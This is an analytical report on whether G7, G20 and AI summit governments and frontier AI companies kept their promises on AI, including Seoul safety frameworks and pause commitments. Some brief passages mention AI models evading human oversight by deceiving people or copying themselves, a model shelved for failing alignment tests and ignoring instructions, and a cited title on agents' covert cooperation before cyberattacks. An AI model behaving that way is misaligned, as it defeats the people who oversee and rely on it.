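| Summit | AI and quantum promises | Scored by December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 0 | – |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 70 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | **127** | **4** | **92%** |

The leaders made no AI promises before 2018, and none in 2020 or 2022. Of the 70 promises from Kananaskis, 22 concern quantum technology. Excluding those, the total across all summits is 105 promises about AI, and the analysts had scored about 4% of them.

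### What the 92% measures

The four scored promises were:

- **Charlevoix (75%).** Promote workforce development and retraining programmes for people who need skills for new jobs or risk being left out, with policies aimed at women and underrepresented groups.
- **Biarritz (100%).** "Continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", by sharing research results and best practices and bringing international AI initiatives together.
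- **Cornwall (94%).** "Aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centric approach, ahead of a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that Canada and France had championed.
- **Hiroshima (100%).** Tell ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a working group to discuss generative AI by the end of 2023.

Three of these are promises to talk. The fourth comes from a statement on AI, but its text doesn't mention AI, so an ordinary retraining scheme would presumably count. It is also the only one that clearly requires governments to run programmes, and it has the lowest score. None of the four commits a government to testing an AI model, restricting one or spending a stated sum. The 92% is good evidence that G7 governments hold the discussions they promise, but almost no evidence of whether they keep harder promises.

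Four scores are weak evidence even for AI promises as a whole. If they were a random sample, their average would have a standard error of about six points. With so few scores, a lead would have to exceed about 19 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 14-point lead over the general average could therefore be luck.

The Hiroshima promise led to an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD now runs a framework through which companies report on how they follow it. At Apulia, the leaders promised to create a "brand" to identify the companies that take part. This promise would have been easy to check, but Kirton doesn't list it among those scored.

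The count of 127 is also generous. The Apulia list includes both the brand and an action plan on AI at work twice, because the leaders mentioned each in two places. The Kananaskis list includes "We will power AI now and into the future" and a line in which the leaders "recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights", although "recognize" doesn't normally signal a commitment.

The leaders' promises have changed more than one would guess from the scores. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix promises dealt with the risks of AI, compared with eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis leaders' statement on AI. The later statement is mostly about getting businesses and public services to use the technology.

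### The Kananaskis promises on AI

Both of the AI promises that Toronto scored for Kananaskis are of this newer kind. The leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, and to adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give each promise 88%. Japan got partial credit on both, the United States on the first and the United Kingdom on the second. All other scores were full marks. The average for these two promises and Kirton's four is 91%.

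Even without a summit, governments have many reasons to help firms adopt AI, so these scores add little to what the earlier four showed. The selectors also passed over promises that would have been easier to judge. In the line after the one on investment, for example, governments promised to publish a common blueprint for AI adoption by smaller firms, and it is easy to check whether they published one.

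One of the unscored promises was clearly kept. The leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025. G7 energy and environment ministers, including the American ones, met in Toronto on 30–31 October and produced the *G7 Energy and AI Work Plan* two months early. They also delivered the minerals roadmap from the same meeting, another document with a deadline. The work plan consists largely of further promises, of which Kirton counts 21.

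The G20 has promised much less. Its leaders made 195 commitments at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, five of them on AI, and Kirton calls most of the five unambitious and focused on Africa. The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026 and has made technology one of three priorities for the Miami summit in mid-December. If the usual timetable holds, final scores for anything the leaders agree there would not appear until late 2027.

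### What the leaders asked for at Evian

The G7 made its most recent promises on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) at the Evian summit in June 2026. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

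These requests will probably score well on compliance. None has a deadline, one meeting would satisfy the first, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets the cyber group decide how much of the second to do.

In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) judges the summit more favorably, arguing that the substance of its digital commitments more than made up for their smaller share of the total. The best support for this is another line he quotes, in which the leaders agreed to share data and work on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. If governments carried that out, it would be a real change. He also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session with the leaders for the first time.

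The more consequential decisions of that month were not G7 commitments. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. After the summit, President Macron said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to the leading American models, and Bitter mentions reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme. A forecaster who read only the Evian statement could not have anticipated either the order or the programme.

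### Six promises from the AI summits

Governments have made their most specific promises about AI safety at the AI summits, rather than at the G7 or G20. The Toronto groups' G7 and G20 scores don't cover these summits, so the verdicts in the table are editorial judgements. Each verdict applies to the signatories as a group and records whether what they promised happened, not whether the summit caused it.

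| Promise | Summit | Key words | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international scientific report | Bletchley, 2023 | "agreed to support" | Next summit | Kept |
| Outside testing of frontier models before and after release | Bletchley, 2023 | "recognise their increasing role" | None | Partly kept |
| A network for the science of AI safety | Seoul, 2024 | "shared ambition to develop" | None | Kept |
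| Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul, 2024 | "plan to collaborate" | Paris summit | Not kept |
| An observatory on AI's energy use | Paris, 2025 | "welcoming" | None | Kept |
| A further summit in Geneva | New Delhi, 2026 | Host announced | 2027 | Too early |

Several of these would probably fail Toronto's test for a commitment, because "recognise" and "welcome" don't bind anyone and an "ambition" hardly does. The governments kept some of them anyway. They kept the promises on testing and thresholds only partly or not at all, and those were the two that could have led to limits on what companies release.

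### The scientific report

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. New Zealand joined a year later. Most of the declaration is too general to check, but one of its aims was a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and a second document set a specific deliverable for that aim.

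The UK government, as chair, announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries had agreed to support an independent report on what frontier AI could do and how it might cause harm. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, and to be published before the next summit. The United Kingdom had already commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and promised to provide the secretariat.

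The next summit was only six months away, and the writers had an interim version ready for it in May 2024. Ministers in Seoul looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. According to the UK government, it was presented in Paris in February 2025. Shorter updates followed, including one covered in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A second full report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

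Governments kept this promise. Only an interim version of the report met the original deadline, but six months was very short for a report of this kind, and governments have supported it for longer than they said they would. Scores for individual countries would vary more, since the United States declined to back the second edition.

It was also an easy promise for everyone except the host. The British government had chosen the chair and taken on the secretariat by the day it announced the agreement, so the other governments mainly had to nominate an expert and not object. The report is therefore a good example of what an AI summit can deliver, a project that one willing government organises and the rest can join with little effort.

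### Testing before release

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed safety testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in the group. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, which is weaker than a text that every government signs.

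In it, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where companies would deploy the models. Each of these is qualified by a phrase such as "depending on their circumstances" or "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". In its press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their own models.

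Only a few signatories to the statement have companies that build frontier models, and the central promise required nothing of the others. So how well the group kept it depends mostly on the United States, and to a lesser extent on the United Kingdom and France.

The British and American governments built testing institutes. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. This matched what the statement described and met its first milestone for the British institute, which was to be ready for the models of 2024.

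Testing has not become a general requirement, though. In September 2026, almost three years after Bletchley, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the idea of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their call suggests that governments were not already making sure that outsiders tested every frontier model. The White House has also announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not releasing it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). American officials may share it privately with allies, but outsiders can't tell whether its tests resemble those of other governments, even though the group's plans included "consistent approaches".

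"Partly kept" is the fairest verdict, though the text is loose enough to support two readings. A critic could rate it lower because the promise covered all frontier models, not just a few examples. A defender could reply that governments only ever recognised a "role", and that they have played one.

### The network of institutes

The second summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on the science of AI safety and a ministers' statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration and its annex, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement. China signed neither text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that it did not rule out taking part again, and it went on to sign the Paris statement.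 (Companies made separate promises in Seoul, about their own safety frameworks.)

In the annex, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes existed six months later, in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the annex but take part only through the European Union, and Kenya joined without signing it.

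In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported it under the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

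The new name seems to reflect a narrower purpose. In the Seoul annex, the leaders suggested that cooperation might include sharing information about models and their risks, and monitoring harms and safety incidents. Since the name change, the network's public work has been about how to run good tests. National aims also differ. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI's work with the network includes reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The leaders in Seoul mentioned nothing like the latter aim.

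Better measurement is a large part of what the leaders asked for. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The promise to develop a network for the science of AI safety counts as kept, because the network exists, has retained its members through changes of government and has published work. If the promise is read to include monitoring incidents, it was only partly kept.

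The network took six months to set up but 26 months to produce its first guidance. An analyst scoring it after one year, as in the Toronto scores, would have had to judge it almost entirely on its existence.

### Shared thresholds for severe risk

The ministers' statement from Seoul contains the most demanding promise in the series. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society "to identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

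A threshold here is a level of capability that triggers a response. For example, governments might agree that a model has crossed one if it gives a novice much more help with making a biological weapon than public sources do. The ministers had already named two dangerous capabilities a model might have: meaningfully helping non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They left the hard part for later, which was deciding how much help is "meaningful" and how to measure it.

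The text that ministers signed committed them only to a plan to collaborate, with an ambition to have proposals ready for others to consider. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the promise sound firmer by describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

The statement from the Paris summit, nine months later, set no thresholds. By then the subject had also lost political support. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft as vague and without firm commitments, with only a cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that United Nations Secretary-General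 António Guterres was still listing "red lines" among future priorities in July 2026. Red lines are prohibitions and differ somewhat from thresholds, but governments would need to settle similar questions to agree on either.

The verdict on this promise is "not kept", with less confidence than for the report or the network. The promise was meant to give the Paris summit something to consider, and the summit's statement contains no sign that it did. However, officials may have exchanged draft proposals in private beforehand, which would have come close to meeting the promise's literal terms.

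Loose wording such as "ambition" and "for consideration" makes promises easy to escape, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the different outcomes, because governments built the network within six months even though it also began as an "ambition". Members of the network only have to meet and compare methods, whereas a shared threshold would commit a government to treating some models as too dangerous to release without safeguards, including models made by its own companies. As with the two Pittsburgh promises, the difference seems to lie more in who would lose domestically than in the drafting.

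### Paris and New Delhi

According to Kirton, 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted the Paris statement of February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement covered many more subjects than the earlier ones, including jobs, energy and access to AI in poorer countries, and it contained little that anyone could check.

Its clearest item is an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, which opened one that April. This was hardly a promise by governments, because the signatories only welcomed work that the agency was about to do.

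The United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement but kept supporting the scientific report and took over as coordinator of the institutes' network. The United States also refused, but it stayed in the network and, four months after Paris, agreed to the long G7 statement on AI at Kananaskis. China signed in Paris but does not belong to the network. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which governments will do the work, at least for promises as general as those in the Paris statement.

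The fourth AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. *Building Momentum*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society, highlights two points from the summit's declaration. The first is transparency about how AI affects people, using data from real-world use. The second is stronger performance across languages and cultures. To score follow-through on either, an analyst would first have to decide who must publish which data, or which languages count, and by when.

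The summit led to an announcement of hosts through 2028, and the next meeting is due in Geneva in 2027. So far, governments have reconvened every time. At Bletchley, they said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. Reconvening is a modest achievement, but several other promises depended on it because the next summit was their only deadline.

### Who keeps track

After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI announced that it would track past and future summit commitments so that people could see what governments had agreed at each summit and how far they had carried it out. It planned to discuss progress with others in the field at two meetings in Geneva in July 2026, one of them the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

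Such a tracker would fill an obvious gap, but the organisation's partners include large AI companies. That is less of a problem for judging governments than for judging the companies themselves. Publishing the scoring rules before the verdicts, as Toronto does, would help, because almost every promise in the series can look kept or broken depending on how strict the rules are.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), researchers linked to Oxford's Martin School, find that the AI summits still rely on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and that this limits their long-term effect on policy. Their findings update a January 2025 memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which proposed two tracks. In the first, countries with significant AI capabilities and the companies based there would make decisions about advanced AI. In the second, a much wider group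 would discuss public benefits. In the July 2026 update, the researchers renew that proposal and argue for a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings.

The record since Bletchley supports the case for a secretariat. The report and the network each had an institution whose staff were responsible for them between summits. No institution was responsible for the thresholds, which were set out in a paragraph of a ministers' statement, and the next host had other priorities. But a secretariat would probably not have been enough to get governments to agree on thresholds, since the Financial Stability Board's far more intensive monitoring did little to move reluctant members on derivatives.

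A smaller group could agree on more, but a first track limited to countries with significant capabilities would be worth little without the United States and China, which have not signed the same document at every summit. Bitter makes a similar point about Evian, where the G7 included the leading companies but not China.

It is too early to judge the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed in November 2026. But anyone tracking compliance could already write down what each signatory would have to do by the Geneva summit to count as having kept its commitments.

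## What AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 and what they did

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers only planned to work on shared risk thresholds, but 16 AI companies promised to set their own. The British and South Korean governments announced these promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this a substantial limitation. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

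### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the companies' commitments. The easiest one to check is that each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise has a specific deliverable and a deadline, which makes it more precise than almost anything governments have promised at the AI summits.

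The companies also promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Bengio and colleagues call such conditional rules if-then commitments. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a new model reaches that threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions, and tests them. It may release the model if the safeguards work, but otherwise it must hold the model back and perhaps stop developing it.

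The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises company safety policies in general for this circularity. The signatories also wrote that their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs of the text "may evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this lets a company weaken even its promise not to deploy a dangerous model. But the signatories did accept one useful constraint, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

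### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. On Toronto's scale, that would be six scores of +1, four of 0 and six of −1, for an average of 0, or 50%.

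The label "fully met" is generous, because the Midas Project (2025) gave no company a grade above B− and found every company's risk thresholds vague. Ten companies, including Meta and xAI, missed some part of the promise.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models, covers all 20 signatories:

| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
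| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) have therefore published a framework. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. METR's count dates from late 2025. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai. (The Future of Life Institute (2025) had marked Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list contradicts this.) The total is still 12 unless one of the other six has published since METR's count.

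The six original signatories without a framework are almost certainly the six marked as failing in the tracker. If so, ten of the original 16 had published something by the deadline, although xAI had only a draft and issued its final version in August 2025. Hardly any company published late, so most of those that missed the deadline seem to have dropped the promise rather than postponed it.

The promise probably caused some companies to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the promise didn't cause those. But *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks in September 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 by November 2025, more than half of them announced that year. Of those 12, only Nvidia's could have first appeared after the Paris deadline, so at least six companies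 published in the six weeks before it. The EU's AI Act, which was already law, may have encouraged them too, but its duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025. The evidence that this promise had an effect is stronger than for most G7 promises.

### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed grading. It comes from researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and scores all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. These fall into four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

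The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks come from a panel of seven experts and cover only five of the 12 companies.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | – |
| Microsoft | 18% | – |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | – |
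| Magic | 11% | – |
| Naver | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – |

The median of 18% measures companies' frameworks against criteria that Stelling and colleagues took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it isn't the share of the Seoul promise that companies kept. Those industries have had decades to develop their risk management, and Stelling and colleagues describe the standard as aspirational. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

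Some of their findings do apply to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An outsider can't tell when a model has crossed such a threshold, so these frameworks fall short of what the companies promised. Most companies also leave themselves discretion over major decisions such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who would have the final say.

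The two gradings agree on the top two companies but rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before a major revision.

### Did the companies follow their frameworks?

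Most of the evidence on what the companies did comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, with implementation still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic's entry is explicitly based on the company's own survey answers. In the 2025 edition, xAI had also described its framework as substantially implemented. xAI is unlikely to have undone that work in a few months, so self-reports are a weak basis for scoring.

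The clearest breach is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, where developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. A threshold is of little use if a company removes it after a model has crossed it, though xAI could reply that the draft wasn't binding.

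The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to settle. Google first released the model in March 2025, labelling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

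Google has the better case on the wording of the commitments. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but they set no date for publishing each model's results. The parliamentarians are more persuasive about the purpose of the promise, because a report published weeks after release comes too late to help outsiders question the release. Calling the model experimental is a weak defence when the public was already using it.

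The signatories also didn't say whether using a model inside the company counts as deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use. Even if that use counts as deployment, the timing may be compatible with the commitments, which require a risk assessment before deployment but make outside testing optional.

### Weaker promises to pause

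By mid-2026, four of the leading signatories had retreated from promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less cautiously. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own.

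The Seoul promise contains no condition about what competitors do. The companies' argument for such a condition has some merit, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the careful developer has less influence over how the world handles it. Governments faced the same temptation over trade barriers. But if every company will pause only when the others do, they can all pass their thresholds without breaking their own frameworks. One of the institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

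With these changes, the companies promise less than they did in 2024. Whether that breaks the Seoul commitments depends on the clause that lets approaches evolve. A company can argue that it followed the agreed procedure only if it explained its revision, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions with no clear justification.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed or restricted a model because of its risks. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. In June, the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. This is close to what companies described in Seoul, where a developer finds a severe risk and reduces it before deploying the model.

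OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is only weak evidence that it would keep its Seoul promise. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Seoul promise applies when a model's severe risks exceed a threshold the company set in advance and the company can't reduce them. A model can fail alignment tests without meeting that condition, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold Astra, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. The decision does show that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product over safety tests, which makes it slightly more likely that the company would keep the promise.

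No signatory appears to have announced that it could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, so the strongest part of the promise has not been tested in public. No one can calculate how often companies keep it either, because outsiders hear about models that companies hold back but may never learn about a model that reached a threshold and was released because the company judged its safeguards good enough.

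### The 2023 promises to the White House

An earlier set of company promises is better documented. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave credit only where a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

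These scores are relevant to Seoul because the signatories there affirmed almost the same eight practices, including sharing information and paying outsiders to report flaws. The ten companies that signed both sets of promises scored 63% on average.

The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and three received the highest score, 66.7%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. The higher figure is impossible, because the average would be only 20.8% even if the other two companies had also scored 66.7%.

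The commitment to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities scored next lowest, at 34%. Watermarking and related ways of identifying AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that don't generate images or audio automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do averaged 84%.

As with Toronto's −1, a zero can mean that the scorers found no evidence. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low score on reporting vulnerabilities, because a reward for finding flaws only works if people know about it. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, often because the commitments were ambiguous.

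In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made further promises to the White House, agreeing to a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits would address a weakness, since seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. It is too early to score this plan.

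### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Parts of the Seoul promise have since become law in the EU. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

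California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. The state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which closes the gap that the Gemini dispute exposed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will also require frameworks from large developers.

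The laws also require developers to report serious incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. California gives developers 15 days, and New York will give them 72 hours. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. If OpenAI reports an incident in California now, a scorer should not credit the report to a voluntary commitment.

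These laws barely affect the count of who published by the Paris deadline, but they make it much harder to tell whether companies' later conduct was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025 alongside its voluntary policy. An analyst could try to separate legal compliance from voluntary follow-through by marking which provisions the law requires and scoring only the rest. METR (2025) has done the first step for a sample framework, labelling the passages that come from the EU code or from SB 53.

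Making commitments legally enforceable could also lead companies to promise less. Once a state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, a firm commitment to pause becomes riskier than a vague one. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason. Competition is at least as likely an explanation.

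Mistral is an example of how much a company's legal and voluntary records can differ. It signed the Seoul commitments and has published no framework, so it counts as having broken its promise. But it also signed the EU code, so it should have given regulators a framework that the public can't read. If Mistral publishes a framework now, nobody will be able to tell whether it did so to keep its Seoul promise or to comply with European law.

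## Using summit records to forecast follow-through on AI declarations

AI companies are now legally required to do some of what they promised in Seoul, but most AI summit promises are not legally binding. To estimate whether signatories will keep one, a forecaster needs to start from the rate at which past summit promises were kept. Only a handful of AI summit promises are old enough to judge. The G7 and G20 record is the largest source, with 447 assessments in Kirton's summary of the G20 alone.

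### Does the older record transfer?

Many of the governments that make G7 and G20 commitments also endorse AI declarations. Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia and South Korea endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to a list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The United States and China did too, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. Four of those governments are G7 members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). These governments have decades of practice in agreeing to summit texts and then deciding how much to do about them, and they probably bring the same habits to AI.

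The texts are also alike in that none is legally binding and the drafters use the same escape clauses. At Evian, the G7 leaders asked their cyber experts to share information "as appropriate". In the Paris Declaration, AI developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". Toronto's coders could sort the declaration's verbs with their existing lists. They would count it as a commitment when governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers, but not when governments only "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting.

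The rates may not carry over to AI summits, where the signatories and the agenda change from one meeting to the next. The same eight members normally sign every G7 text, while each AI summit has a new host and a different list of signatories. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and endorsed the New Delhi text. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) traces a shift in the agenda from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. A commitment can therefore come due at a summit where participants are less interested in it. Ministers in Seoul wanted proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said, according to RUSI, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

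AI summits are also irregularly spaced, with gaps that have ranged from six months to 16 months (New Delhi to Geneva), while Toronto's scores cover about a year. A deadline of "by the next summit" can therefore be tight or comfortable, and signatories don't always know which when they agree to it.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* points to the lack of a durable secretariat as a weakness. That is a good argument for reform, but not a good reason to disregard the G7 and G20 record, because those summits have no permanent secretariat either. They do have a settled yearly cycle of preparatory meetings, and outsiders publish a grade at the end of it, while nobody grades the AI summits every year.

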